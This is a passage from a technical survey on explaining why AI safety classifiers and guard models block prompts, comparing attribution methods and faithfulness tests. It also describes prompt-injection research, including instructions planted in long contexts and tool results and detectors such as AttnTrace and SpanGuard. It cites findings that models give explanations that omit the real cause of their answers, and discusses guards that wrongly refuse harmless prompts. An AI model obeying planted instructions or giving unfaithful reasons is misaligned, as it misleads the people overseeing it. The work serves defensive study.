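Developers need a score for a whole file or tool description, not for each of its tokens. Adding up the token scores gives one, but it can favour long segments and hide strong effects that cancel out. For example, a 40-token tool description with three tokens scoring +3, +2 and −4 and the rest scoring zero totals +1, while a server log with 10,000 tokens scoring +0.001 each totals +10.

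| How to combine the scores | Tool description | Server log |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 10 |
| Mean | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Mean of the five highest | 1 | 0.001 |
| Positive and negative sums | +5 and −4 | +10 and 0 |

The sum is right for dividing up the total effect, and the log's many tiny contributions may be real. But it hides the two words in the tool description that a developer might want to change. The mean corrects for length, but a single bad word in a forty-page file would barely change it. The mean of the highest few scores avoids both problems, though it ignores negative scores. A reasonable report would give the positive and negative sums along with the few highest-scoring tokens.

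*SG-Bench* (2024) adds up the gradients of a word's tokens before taking the length, so opposite gradients cancel even though the length itself has no sign. It then rescales the scores in each prompt to run from 0 to 1, so the highest-scoring word always gets 1, even if no word mattered much.

To get a span, the investigator can join neighbouring tokens that score above a cut-off, allowing short gaps for words like "of". They can then check the span by deleting it from the full prompt.

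### Which output to differentiate

For an encoder such as Prompt Guard, the natural output to explain is the logit of the harmful label. If the provider splits the prompt into windows and keeps only the highest score, the gradient is zero for every token outside the highest-scoring window. A second window that would also trigger the block then looks irrelevant, so the investigator should explain each high-scoring window separately.

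For a guard that answers in words, the best quantity to differentiate is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", at the position where the guard gives its verdict. A token that raises both logits by 5 doesn't affect the verdict, but differentiating only the "unsafe" logit would make it look important. Liu and colleagues' most general method, Fisher Scope, measures how each token affects the probabilities of all possible next words. If a guard gives nearly all the probability to "safe" and "unsafe", their formula reduces to the gradient of this difference, up to a constant.

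Contrasting two answers can still produce attributions that are hard to interpret. *First Token Matters* (2026) used contrastive objectives to explain why reasoning models begin to comply with a request. Most of the attribution fell on verbs like "Write" and on formatting, with much less on the words that named a risk. A guard built on such a model might behave similarly, in which case a faithful attribution would look implausible.

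For a probe, the investigator differentiates the weighted sum that *σ* turns into a score. The gradient has to pass back through the main model's layers to reach the tokens, so the investigator needs the main model's weights as well as the probe's.

A judge that reasons before its verdict is much harder to explain this way. Suppose it writes that the prompt "mentions pandemic strains" and then answers "unsafe". The gradient of the verdict points largely to the judge's own sentence. The prompt influenced the verdict mainly through the words the judge wrote, but an ordinary gradient can't pass through the judge's choice of each word. The investigator could instead explain the probability of the whole written argument, but this mixes the causes of the verdict with the causes of the argument's phrasing.

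### Attention weights as explanations

Most language models and safety classifiers are transformers, which move information between tokens by a mechanism called attention. At each layer, several attention "heads" assign every token a set of weights over the tokens it can receive information from. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information comes from each. Because the network already computes these weights, they are a convenient candidate for explaining its output.

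Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against this. They found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation. They showed that even when alternative weights can be found, they do badly on a simple diagnostic test, so their existence doesn't prove that the original weights are uninformative. Both papers mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design that typically had a single layer of attention.

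Experiments by Serrano and Smith fall in between. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that the tokens with the highest weights generally influenced the output more than those with the lowest, but that Serrano and Smith had to remove many tokens before the classifier's decision changed. Redundant text could explain part of this, as in case 1.

The dispute remains unresolved, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports what may be the most relevant finding for safety classifiers. Attention weights agreed with other importance measures on tasks that compare two texts, but were not faithful on tasks with only one text. An encoder that screens a prompt reads only one text, while a guard that reads a policy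 alongside the prompt is closer to the two-text case, though that study did not test such a guard.

Attention weights have no sign, so a sentence that makes the prompt look safe to the guard may also get a high weight. Multiplying the weights by gradients helps, and some newer methods combine attention with gradients, such as Grad-ELLM in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

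### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output logit, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer down to the tokens. The shares are called relevance. At an ordinary linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two inputs supplied two thirds and one third of its value, they get 4 and 2. Total relevance should stay roughly the same from layer to layer.

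This rule doesn't suit attention, where the network multiplies computed quantities and uses the softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to 1. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives new rules for these steps. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half the relevance. For the softmax, the method uses a straight-line approximation at the current value, and some relevance goes to a constant term instead of the tokens. Normalization layers pass relevance through unchanged. An earlier version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the information they weight.

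Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two effects on the model's output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely each method's scores correlate with leave-one-out scores on the encoder BERT. Higher values are better in every column. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together.

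| Method | Gap: Llama 2, film reviews | Gap: Llama 2, Wikipedia | Correlation: BERT, review sentences | Correlation: BERT, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | 0.18 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Both studies ranked the LRP methods above integrated gradients, although *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods tested for picking influential tokens. The low correlations with leave-one-out are weaker evidence against AttnLRP than they seem, because leave-one-out misses redundant triggers. You et al. also ran a removal test like Achtibat's, in which AttnLRP beat leave-one-out on both sets of reviews.

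Their other objection is that LRP's scores can depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the halving rule gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. You et al. confirmed the effect in a small network without softmax, where two equivalent versions gave scores that correlated at only 0.79. In a standard transformer, the softmax prevents this regrouping, so it is unclear how much the problem matters there.

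*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, the part of the network that represents each token's position. This could matter for long prompts, since Chen and colleagues found that guards react differently to the same passage depending on where it appears.

Achtibat and colleagues released AttnLRP as an open-source library, LXT, with an example for Llama models. Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama, so adapting the example should be fairly easy.

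### AttnTrace

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) use attention to find which parts of a long context led a model to its response. A simple version splits the context into segments and averages the attention from the response to each segment's tokens. They identified two problems with this. Attention concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, which makes the average noisy. And when several segments could each produce the response, the model divides its attention among them, so each looks weaker, as in case 1.

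AttnTrace scores each segment by averaging the attention on only the five tokens that receive the most. It draws a random 40% of the segments, scores them, and repeats this 30 times. A segment's final score is its average over the 30 draws, counting zero when it is absent. Many draws leave out some of the competing segments, so the remaining ones receive more attention.

The researchers planted an instruction five times in contexts of about 11,000 words, split the contexts into 100-word segments, and used each method to select five segments. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

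| Method | Share of named segments that contained planted text |
|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 99% |
| Inclusion test | 94% |
| Simple average of attention | 77% |
| Shapley values (estimated) | 68% |
| Leave-one-out | 17% |
| Gradient | 6% |

Leave-one-out probably did so badly because four copies of the instruction remained whenever it removed one. The inclusion test performed almost as well as AttnTrace and was about five times faster, but it would do worse if the planted texts worked only in combination, as in case 2. When two planted texts had to work together, AttnTrace matched or slightly beat TracLLM, the layered search.

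AttnTrace can also reduce false positives. DataSentinel, the detector that PromptLocate builds on, flagged every clean long context in one test. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the three segments that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean contexts and missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type.

None of this shows that AttnTrace can explain a guard's verdict. The method would need adjusting, because a guard's response may be a single word, and the attention that produces that word comes from the token before it. AttnTrace would also rank segments much the same way whether they pushed the guard towards "safe" or "unsafe".

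### Applications to safety decisions

Subramanian and colleagues tested gradient methods on 146 conversations in which a chat model gave an unsafe reply. They compared the results with labels based on replacing parts of the conversation and regenerating the replies. Gradient-times-input ranked a correct message first in 72% of cases, compared with 50% for integrated gradients. Both were close to chance at separating the relevant text within a message from the rest, scoring 0.52 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which can differ from the effect of deleting text when that effect saturates or is spread over many words.

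*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) combined gradient-based token scores by sentence to test whether a model's safety judgements relied more on a prompt's background or on its question. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not clearly prioritise the question, but a version trained to reason about the consequences of a request did. This suggests that background material in a harmless agent prompt could contribute to a refusal, though both versions were chat models, not separate classifiers.

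In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for words that make models refuse harmless prompts. For each of 25 models, they trained a small encoder to predict the model's refusals, using its decisions on prompts from a pool of 30,000. They then scored each token by running integrated gradients on the encoder, and divided the score by how common the token is in English. Frequent triggers included "sneak" and the fragment "ians", which may come from words for nationalities. Dividing by frequency makes the list easier to read, but it can hide a common word that affected the prediction, so the unadjusted scores are also worth checking when debugging a prompt.

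These three studies explain chat models or an imitation of one. The same methods could explain a guard model's verdict using only the guard's weights. A provider could therefore run them whenever its classifier blocks a prompt, and a developer who hosts an open-weight guard could do the same.

An outside developer has to use a stand-in for the classifier. Wang and colleagues had some success using Llama-3.1-8B to trace planted instructions that had misled other models. Removing the five segments it picked reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This may work less well for false positives, because an instruction that misleads one model will often influence another, while a false positive may come from a quirk of one classifier's training. Pu and colleagues train an imitation on the target's own decisions, which handles this problem better, but a developer would first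 have to collect thousands of verdicts.

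## Classifiers that mark the offending words themselves

Removal tests, Shapley values and gradients explain a verdict after the classifier has reached it. Some classifiers instead mark the offending words themselves, usually in the same pass through the network that produces the verdict. This saves the developer further tests, but the marked words explain the verdict only if the classifier relied on them. Some designs guarantee that it did. In others, a separate part of the network learns to highlight the words that a person or another model would pick, and those words may have had little effect on the verdict.

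### Scoring windows separately

A provider that splits a long prompt into windows for a small encoder must combine the windows' scores. Maximum pooling uses the highest window score as the score for the whole prompt. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the provider cuts the flu newsletter prompt into four windows, which score 0.1 (system prompt), 0.6 (tool descriptions), 0.9 (flu report) and 0.2 (user message).

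| How the provider combines the scores | Full prompt | Without the flu report | Without the report and the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Maximum pooling gives an exact location. The flu report alone produced the 0.9, because the encoder processed nothing else when it scored that window. The tool descriptions would also trigger a block on their own, so the provider should report every window above the threshold, not just the highest-scoring one. Each of these windows is a minimal sufficient set, and together they form the only minimal removal set. The provider can identify these sets without running another test.

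One window also can't dilute another, so the rule connecting sufficient sets and removal sets holds exactly as long as the window boundaries don't move. If the provider starts a new window every 500 tokens, deleting a paragraph shifts every later boundary and may create a new window that scores high. Cutting the prompt into windows at segment boundaries avoids this. Averaging the window scores brings dilution back, since every harmless window lowers the average.

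Maximum pooling misses triggers that work only in combination, as in case 2, when they fall in different windows. That suits a developer whose prompt is harmless, but it lets through harmful requests spread over a long prompt. False positives also accumulate as prompts get longer. If an encoder wrongly flags one harmless window in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will block about 18% of harmless prompts that are 200 windows long.

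### Token scores and the text before them

A probe can score every token from the main model's activations and pool the results in the same way. Maximum pooling then identifies exactly which token's activations determined the verdict. This is weaker evidence of which text caused the verdict than the highest-scoring window is, because most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at each token depend on all the text before it. The highest score might fall on the word "summary" in the user's message, thousands of tokens after the flu report that caused it.

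The first token whose score passes the threshold is more informative. Later text can't affect that score, so the probe would block the prompt if it ended at that token but not if it ended any earlier. PromptLocate's group search needs repeated tests to find this point, while a token probe finds it in one pass. In case 1, with the tool descriptions first, the score passes the threshold in the tool descriptions, so the developer has to remove them and run the probe again to find the flu report. In case 2, the score passes the threshold in the flu report, although the tool descriptions were just as necessary to trigger the block. This method doesn't work for an encoder that processes text in both directions, because each token's activations also depend on the text after it.

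*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to score each token using the last layer of a chat model. Scoring a token takes 0.4 milliseconds, while the chat model takes 48 milliseconds to generate one. The verdict on a prompt is the score at its final token, so each earlier score is roughly the verdict the prompt would have received if it had ended there.

No large set of labelled tokens existed for training, so every token started with the label of its whole text, and even "the" counted as unsafe in an unsafe prompt. During training, the method kept one typical set of activations for safe tokens and one for unsafe tokens, called prototypes, and updated them from the tokens the network classified most confidently. It then moved each token's label towards the nearer prototype:

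*new label = σ × old label + (1 − σ) × prototype's label*

The value of *σ* fell from 0.98 to 0.5, which gave the prototypes more weight as they became more reliable. The token labels are therefore partly the network's own predictions, but training on them still improved the verdicts. The average F1 on prompts was 78.1 with this refinement, 76.7 with no token training and 75.8 with the crude labels alone. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged, and a perfect score is 100.

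To test the token scores, two annotators labelled 2,694 tokens in 30 pairs of prompts and replies, and ShieldHead scored an F1 of 84.7. But the annotators marked every token after the first unsafe one in a text as unsafe, so 1,745 of the tokens were labelled unsafe, and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 78.6. A score that rises when risk appears and then stays high would also do well on these labels, so the result is weak evidence that ShieldHead can pick out the words responsible.

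### LEG: one encoder with two outputs

LEG, the guard introduced in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, has a separate output for marking words. An encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, *hᵢ*, that reflects its context. Two small classifiers, called heads, use these lists. The word head labels each token safe or unsafe from its own *hᵢ*. The prompt head gives the verdict from a weighted average of all of them:

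*v = Σ αᵢhᵢ*

The network computes the weights *αᵢ* from the tokens, and the weights add up to 1. This is called attention pooling. The researchers trained three sizes of LEG, from 22 million to 304 million parameters, and trained the encoder and both heads together.

Training the word head required word labels, but existing safety datasets only label whole prompts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini produce them. To try to catch cases where the model merely went along with the question, they asked it about each prompt twice, once why the prompt was considered safe and once why it was considered unsafe, and requested a list of the words responsible each time. They kept the labels only if both answers agreed with the dataset's verdict on the prompt, and used only the words that appeared in both lists. This produced word labels for 66% of the prompts in AEGIS2.0, a collection of labelled prompts.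 LEG learned only the verdict from the rest.

Training also penalised the word head more heavily for missing an unsafe use of a word that is usually unsafe in the training data, as "kill" might be. Harmless uses, as in killing a computer process, got no extra weight. The extra penalty improved results in 22 of 36 comparisons, so its benefit is modest.

The researchers compared the words each method marked on AEGIS2.0 with GPT-4o-mini's labels:

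| Method | F1 against the labels |
|---|---|
| LEG, large version | 79.6 |
| Word classifier with no prompt head | 69.5 |
| SHAP | 45.9 |
| LIME | 31.7 |

These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, which is a form of plausibility. LEG was trained on such labels, while SHAP and LIME used them only to tune a cut-off. SHAP and LIME also explained a different classifier, which had learned verdicts but no word labels. If that classifier relied on a word GPT-4o-mini hadn't listed, a faithful explanation would score lower for including it. The problem is clearest in the second row, where the classifier gives no verdict on the prompt and so has no decision to explain, yet still beats SHAP by more than 23 points.

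The labels also only partly match what people would mark. One human expert labelled 50 prompts from AEGIS2.0, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about where a phrase began and ended. LEG's F1 against the expert's labels was 66.1, while GPT-4o-mini's was 53.3 when it was simply asked to list the unsafe words.

To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the words that LEG marked most confidently and ran its prompt head again. On AEGIS2.0, the F1 for unsafe verdicts fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. The marked words clearly affect the verdict, but the researchers report no comparison with masking three random words, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from damaging the text. The drop was smaller for the version of LEG trained and tested on WildGuardMix, another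 collection. Masking three words there lowered F1 only from 88.0 to 77.7, so most of that version's verdicts must not have depended on those words alone.

The word head can also mark words that the prompt head doesn't rely on in the same prompt. Both heads use the same *hᵢ*, but each has its own weights, and nothing in the training requires the two to match. The prompt head might respond to the name of an epidemiology database while the word head marks "strain" because GPT-4o-mini tended to list words like that.

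LEG's design does contain a more direct answer. The prompt head applies a weighted sum to *v*, and *v* is itself a weighted sum, so its output splits exactly into one term per token:

*logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe" = Σ αᵢ (u · hᵢ) + constant*

Here *u* is the difference between the prompt head's weights for "unsafe" and "safe". A provider could compute these terms with very little computation and check whether the word head marks the same tokens. The terms have the same limitation as token probes, because each *hᵢ* already contains information from the rest of the prompt.

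### Labels for words that only look harmful

LEG has a more basic problem for a developer with a false positive. Its word head is trained to mark no words in a harmless prompt, so if the prompt head wrongly blocks one, a perfectly trained word head wouldn't show the developer which words to look at. The researchers tested LEG's prompt verdicts on XSTest, where the best version reached an F1 of 92.9, but they didn't test the word head there because XSTest has no word labels.

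*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that labels the offending words in prompts. It has 6,011 prompts, about half of them safe, and 21 kinds of label. Fourteen are for harmful acts and content, six are for targets, such as a person, an organisation or a place, and one is for text that looks harmful but isn't. For example, in "How do I kill the lights?", the annotators mark the whole phrase "kill the lights" as harmless instead of marking "kill" as a criminal act. Labels can also be nested, so a target can have its own label within a longer labelled phrase describing what someone wants to do to it. Plainly harmless prompts get no labels.

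People annotated the first 1,000 prompts while refining the rules. A language model then drafted the remaining labels, software discarded any that didn't match the text or the list of categories, and people reviewed each prompt. About 12% of the dataset consists of paraphrases that another model wrote to add examples to rare categories.

A guard trained on REMEDy could mark the misleading phrase in a harmless prompt and label it harmless. If the guard still blocked the prompt, the developer would have a plausible trigger to test. But the labels record how people interpret a phrase, so a guard could reproduce them perfectly while basing its verdict on something else.

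### Labels from replayed conversations

Labels can also come from experiments. To check gradient methods on a chat model's unsafe replies, Subramanian and colleagues replaced a user message, or part of one, with neutral text and regenerated the replies. If the unsafe score fell by at least 0.40, they labelled the replaced text as strong evidence. A fall of 0.25 to 0.40 counted as weak evidence. These labels are causal because they record which replacements changed the chat model's behaviour, but they don't explain a classifier's verdict.

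The researchers used the labels to train MTAG-Probe. An encoder processes each message separately, and a small second network combines the results across the conversation, so whether a message counts as evidence can depend on the messages before it. Three heads then classify the whole conversation, each user message and each user token.

| | MTAG-Probe | Model that gave the unsafe reply | Separate model acting as judge |
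|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for finding the right messages | 63.6 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| Named evidence in conversations that had none | 28.7% | 99.3% | 94.7% |

Subramanian and colleagues also deleted up to 15% of the users' words, starting with those that MTAG-Probe ranked highest. This changed 48.4% of MTAG-Probe's unsafe verdicts to safe. When they instead deleted random words from the messages MTAG-Probe had picked, 44.0% still changed, so most of the benefit came from finding the right message rather than the right words. On another set of conversations, deleting the highest-ranked words changed 50.6% of the unsafe verdicts from Llama Guard, which wasn't used in the training, compared with 17.7% for random deletions.

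A version without the network that combines messages was better at detecting unsafe conversations, scoring 97.5 against the full version's 94.5 on a measure of how well it ranked them, but deleting the words it ranked highest changed only 17.0% of its verdicts. A provider therefore can't assume that its most accurate classifier will also be the best at locating the offending words.

MTAG-Probe marked evidence in 42.2% of 587 harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, a slightly worse false positive rate than the 37.1% for a simple list of suspicious words. It also marks only what users wrote, while most of the text in an agent prompt may come from tools and files, so it could not have marked the epidemiology servers in Famulare's set-up.

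### Comparing two explanations of the text

LLaDA-Guard, the guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, has no word head. It is based on a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The guard hides part of the prompt and measures how well the model can restore it when told that the prompt is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. The score is the difference:

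*s = log P(hidden words | visible text, "unsafe") − log P(hidden words | visible text, "safe")*

A positive score means "unsafe". In "How do I kill a Python process?", for example, the model might give "kill" a probability of 0.2 under "unsafe" and 0.1 under "safe", which adds 0.69 to the score. If it gives "Python" 0.01 under "unsafe" and 0.05 under "safe", that subtracts 1.61, and the prompt passes. In practice, the guard hides 15% of the tokens at random, three times for each label, and averages the results.

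Because every word can affect the score, a single alarming word should have less influence than in a guard that only predicts a verdict. The results partly support this. LLaDA-Guard passed 87.9% of harmless prompts like "how to kill a mosquito", compared with 80.2% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 77.0% for WildGuard, two guards with similar overall accuracy. Llama Guard 3 passed 94.8% but was less accurate overall. LLaDA-Guard was also less sensitive than several other guards to where the decisive phrase appeared in a long prompt.

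The terms for individual words directly suggest where the trigger is. The researchers instead evaluated leave-one-out, masking one token at a time, which takes extra passes through the model and can miss redundant triggers. They had LLaDA-Guard rewrite the tokens this method ranked highest in unsafe prompts to make them harmless, then used Qwen3Guard to judge whether the result was safe. When LLaDA-Guard could edit the most tokens, this succeeded for 60.7% of prompts on average across three datasets. Ranking tokens by LLaDA-Guard's attention weights instead gave 53.0%, and using the attention weights of the best other guard gave 52.1%.

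The advantage was greater when the researchers allowed the fewest edits, with a success rate of 37.6% against 21.3% for LLaDA-Guard's attention weights. But success rates varied widely between datasets. Both of LLaDA-Guard's methods succeeded 99% of the time on XSTest, but only 17% and 15% of the time on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Because Qwen3Guard classified the results, the experiment shows that the chosen words affect another guard's verdicts, but it is only indirect evidence that they explain LLaDA-Guard's own.

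### Cutting first and judging afterwards

*SPANGUARD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) screens the results of an agent's tool calls for planted instructions. It locates suspect text before reaching an overall verdict, by dividing each result into blocks and having a small language model judge each block separately. This works like maximum pooling over windows, except that the block boundaries follow the text's own divisions and the model receives some context.

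To make the blocks, SpanGuard splits the text into sentences and, like PromptLocate, also cuts between neighbouring words whose embeddings differ too much. It then goes through the pieces from left to right. A piece joins the current block if a language model assigns its first token a high enough probability given that block. Otherwise, the piece starts a new block. Wang and colleagues set the probability cut-off using only harmless tool results, aiming for a false-boundary rate of 15%.

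The judge receives the block, the user's task, and the tool call and result field that the block came from. It decides whether the block gives the assistant an instruction and, if so, whether the user's task authorizes it. SpanGuard removes the block unless the judge clearly answers that it contains no unauthorized instruction. It then passes the rest of the result to the agent.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, SpanGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 30.8% to 0.3%. The share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 73.7% to 70.5%. A separate comparison shows how much the size of the blocks matters:

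| Text judged at one time | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Judgments per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tool result | 0% | 20% | 6.8 |
| Block | 2% | 69% | 36.8 |
| Sentence | 22% | 54% | 114.4 |

Judging the whole result stopped every attack but ruined most tasks, presumably because the agent lost the data it needed along with the planted text. A provider that blocks an entire prompt because of one segment causes the same kind of damage. Judging single sentences missed attacks, probably because part of an instruction can look harmless without the sentences around it.

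Including the provenance also cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 3.7% to 0.3%, but it lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about three percentage points. In another test, asking the judge directly whether a block was an injection let 18.3% of attacks through, compared with 0.8% for the two-part question. SpanGuard added 3.9 seconds because it makes many judgments, while PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove planted text in one step, added 0.9 seconds.

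SpanGuard looks for unauthorized instructions, so it wouldn't explain why a biology classifier blocked a flu newsletter. But a provider could build a topic classifier the same way. A judge given the flu report, its source, and the user's request for a vaccination newsletter might well allow the report. If it didn't, the provider would know which block the judge had rejected and could remove it instead of ending the session.

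### Quoted phrases and written reasons

A guard that generates text can quote the words it flags. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B. LR-Guard first generates "safe" or "unsafe", then a short structured answer that repeats the label and lists the unsafe phrases. It learned to pick out these phrases by training on LEG's labels. Its F1 against those labels on AEGIS2.0 was 77.7, slightly below LEG's 79.6, but it did better on unfamiliar data. When both guards had been trained on AEGIS2.0, LR-Guard scored 72.9 on WildGuardMix and LEG scored 66.7.

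A classifier that quotes phrases from an agent prompt may not reproduce them exactly, so software has to check that each one occurs there. A phrase may also occur many times, such as a server's name that appears in ten tool descriptions, and the quotation alone doesn't show which copy mattered. More importantly, LR-Guard generates the phrases after its first verdict, so they can't have caused that verdict.

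Islam and colleagues started from a slower guard that writes out the best harmless reading of a prompt, then the best harmful reading, and then compares the two. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 learned tokens, which it processes in one pass. If someone requests an explanation, a second component turns the activations at those tokens into sentences like those the slower guard would have written. Their similarity to the slower guard's text averaged 0.83 to 0.89, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

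That similarity shows how well LR-Guard imitates another model's reasons. To test whether the 32 tokens affect the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced the tokens' activations with those from another prompt. Activations from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the correct answer, and those from a prompt with the same label raised it on average, so the tokens do influence the verdict. The experiment doesn't test whether the sentences describe that influence accurately, and Islam and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not reflect how a model decided.

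A judge can instead write its reasons before its verdict. It then generates the verdict from text that includes those reasons, but they can still leave out the real cause. Islam and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others in which the correct answer to every example question in a prompt was (A). Language models then chose (A) more often for new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A safety judge could similarly react to a server's name but give a sensible explanation based on the flu report.

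Models also tend to give reasons whenever someone asks for them. In the conversations that Subramanian and colleagues tested, both language models named evidence in at least 94.7% of the cases that had none. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, GPT-4o-mini failed to produce usable labels for about a third of the AEGIS2.0 prompts, at least partly because the wording of the question influenced its answers. Asking a judge why it blocked a harmless prompt is the same kind of leading question. It is safer to have the judge assess the prompt again without mentioning the block, and to let it answer that nothing is wrong. If it still names a phrase, the developer can remove that phrase and run the judge several more times to see whether the verdict changes.

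## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Every attribution method identifies some text as the trigger, even if the classifier didn't rely on that text. Researchers can't look up the true cause of a verdict in a network with millions of weights, so they change the prompt or the classifier and check whether the outcome fits what the attribution implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, because each test checks a different interpretation of what an explanation claims. For example, "This span triggered the block" could mean that removing the span would lift the block, or that the classifier would block the span alone.

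### Removing the named text, or keeping only it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two readings into the most widely used tests. If *E* is the text that an attribution names, then:

*comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without E)*

*sufficiency = v(N) − v(E)*

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because a low value means that *E* alone keeps the score high. Some later papers reverse the sign.

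Suppose the flu newsletter prompt also contains a leaflet *L* on spraying for mosquitoes. The full prompt scores 0.9. The tool descriptions *T* and the flu report *R* score 0.7 together but 0.1 each alone. *L* scores 0.4, whether alone or combined with just one of *T* and *R*.

| Text named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| *L* | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

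*T* is the better answer by comprehensiveness and *L* by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is correct in general, and that anyone choosing one has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. A developer who wants to repair this prompt should use comprehensiveness, since removing *T* brings the score below a threshold of 0.5 and removing *L* doesn't. Sufficiency is more relevant to someone who wants a short example to send to the provider.

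An attribution can get the highest possible comprehensiveness by naming the whole prompt, so comparisons only make sense between attributions of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. Even at equal length, a span can score well only because removing it leaves text unlike the classifier's training data. Sufficiency gives misleadingly high scores to text that the classifier would flag on its own but that had no effect in the full prompt because the surrounding text diluted it. It also gives high scores to fragments like the single word "did", which was enough for one of the models that Feng and colleagues tested to keep its original prediction.

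On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, gradients 0.14, attention weights 0.13 and random scores 0.06. Attention was the most plausible of the three methods, meaning it agreed best with the words people had marked, but it was the least comprehensive. The classifier was a BERT encoder with a recurrent layer. This ranking of methods is now mainly of historical interest, though the two tests are still standard.

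Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that explanations can score much higher without getting better. They trained a second model to recognise reviews with words missing. When it detected one, their program replaced the classifier's answer with one that would improve the score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score of attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although accuracy on complete reviews didn't change and the explanations were generally the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above what any real method had achieved without this manipulation.

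A safety classifier might treat damaged text as harmless, although no provider is likely to design one that way. Removing almost any span from the prompt would then lift the block. A developer can detect this problem only by removing other spans too.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A single removal tests only the top of a ranking. A deletion curve tests all of it, by removing the segments from most to least important and recording the score after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and adds the segments in the same order. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write the two summary numbers as averages over every *k* from 0 to the number of segments:

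*deletion = average of v(N) − v(N without the top k)*

*insertion = average of v(N) − v(the top k alone)*

A good ranking has a high deletion number and a low insertion number. In the original four-segment newsletter prompt, where only *T* and *R* matter, one ranking might put *R* second and another might put it last:

| Ranking | Case 1 (either suffices): deletion | Case 1: insertion | Case 2 (both needed): deletion | Case 2: insertion |
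|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*, *R*, then the others | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| *T*, the others, then *R* | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In case 2, removing *T* already lowers the score to 0.1, so the deletion curve does not penalise a ranking that puts *R* last. In case 1, adding *T* already raises the score to 0.8, so the insertion curve hardly penalises the same mistake. Both tests are therefore worth running.

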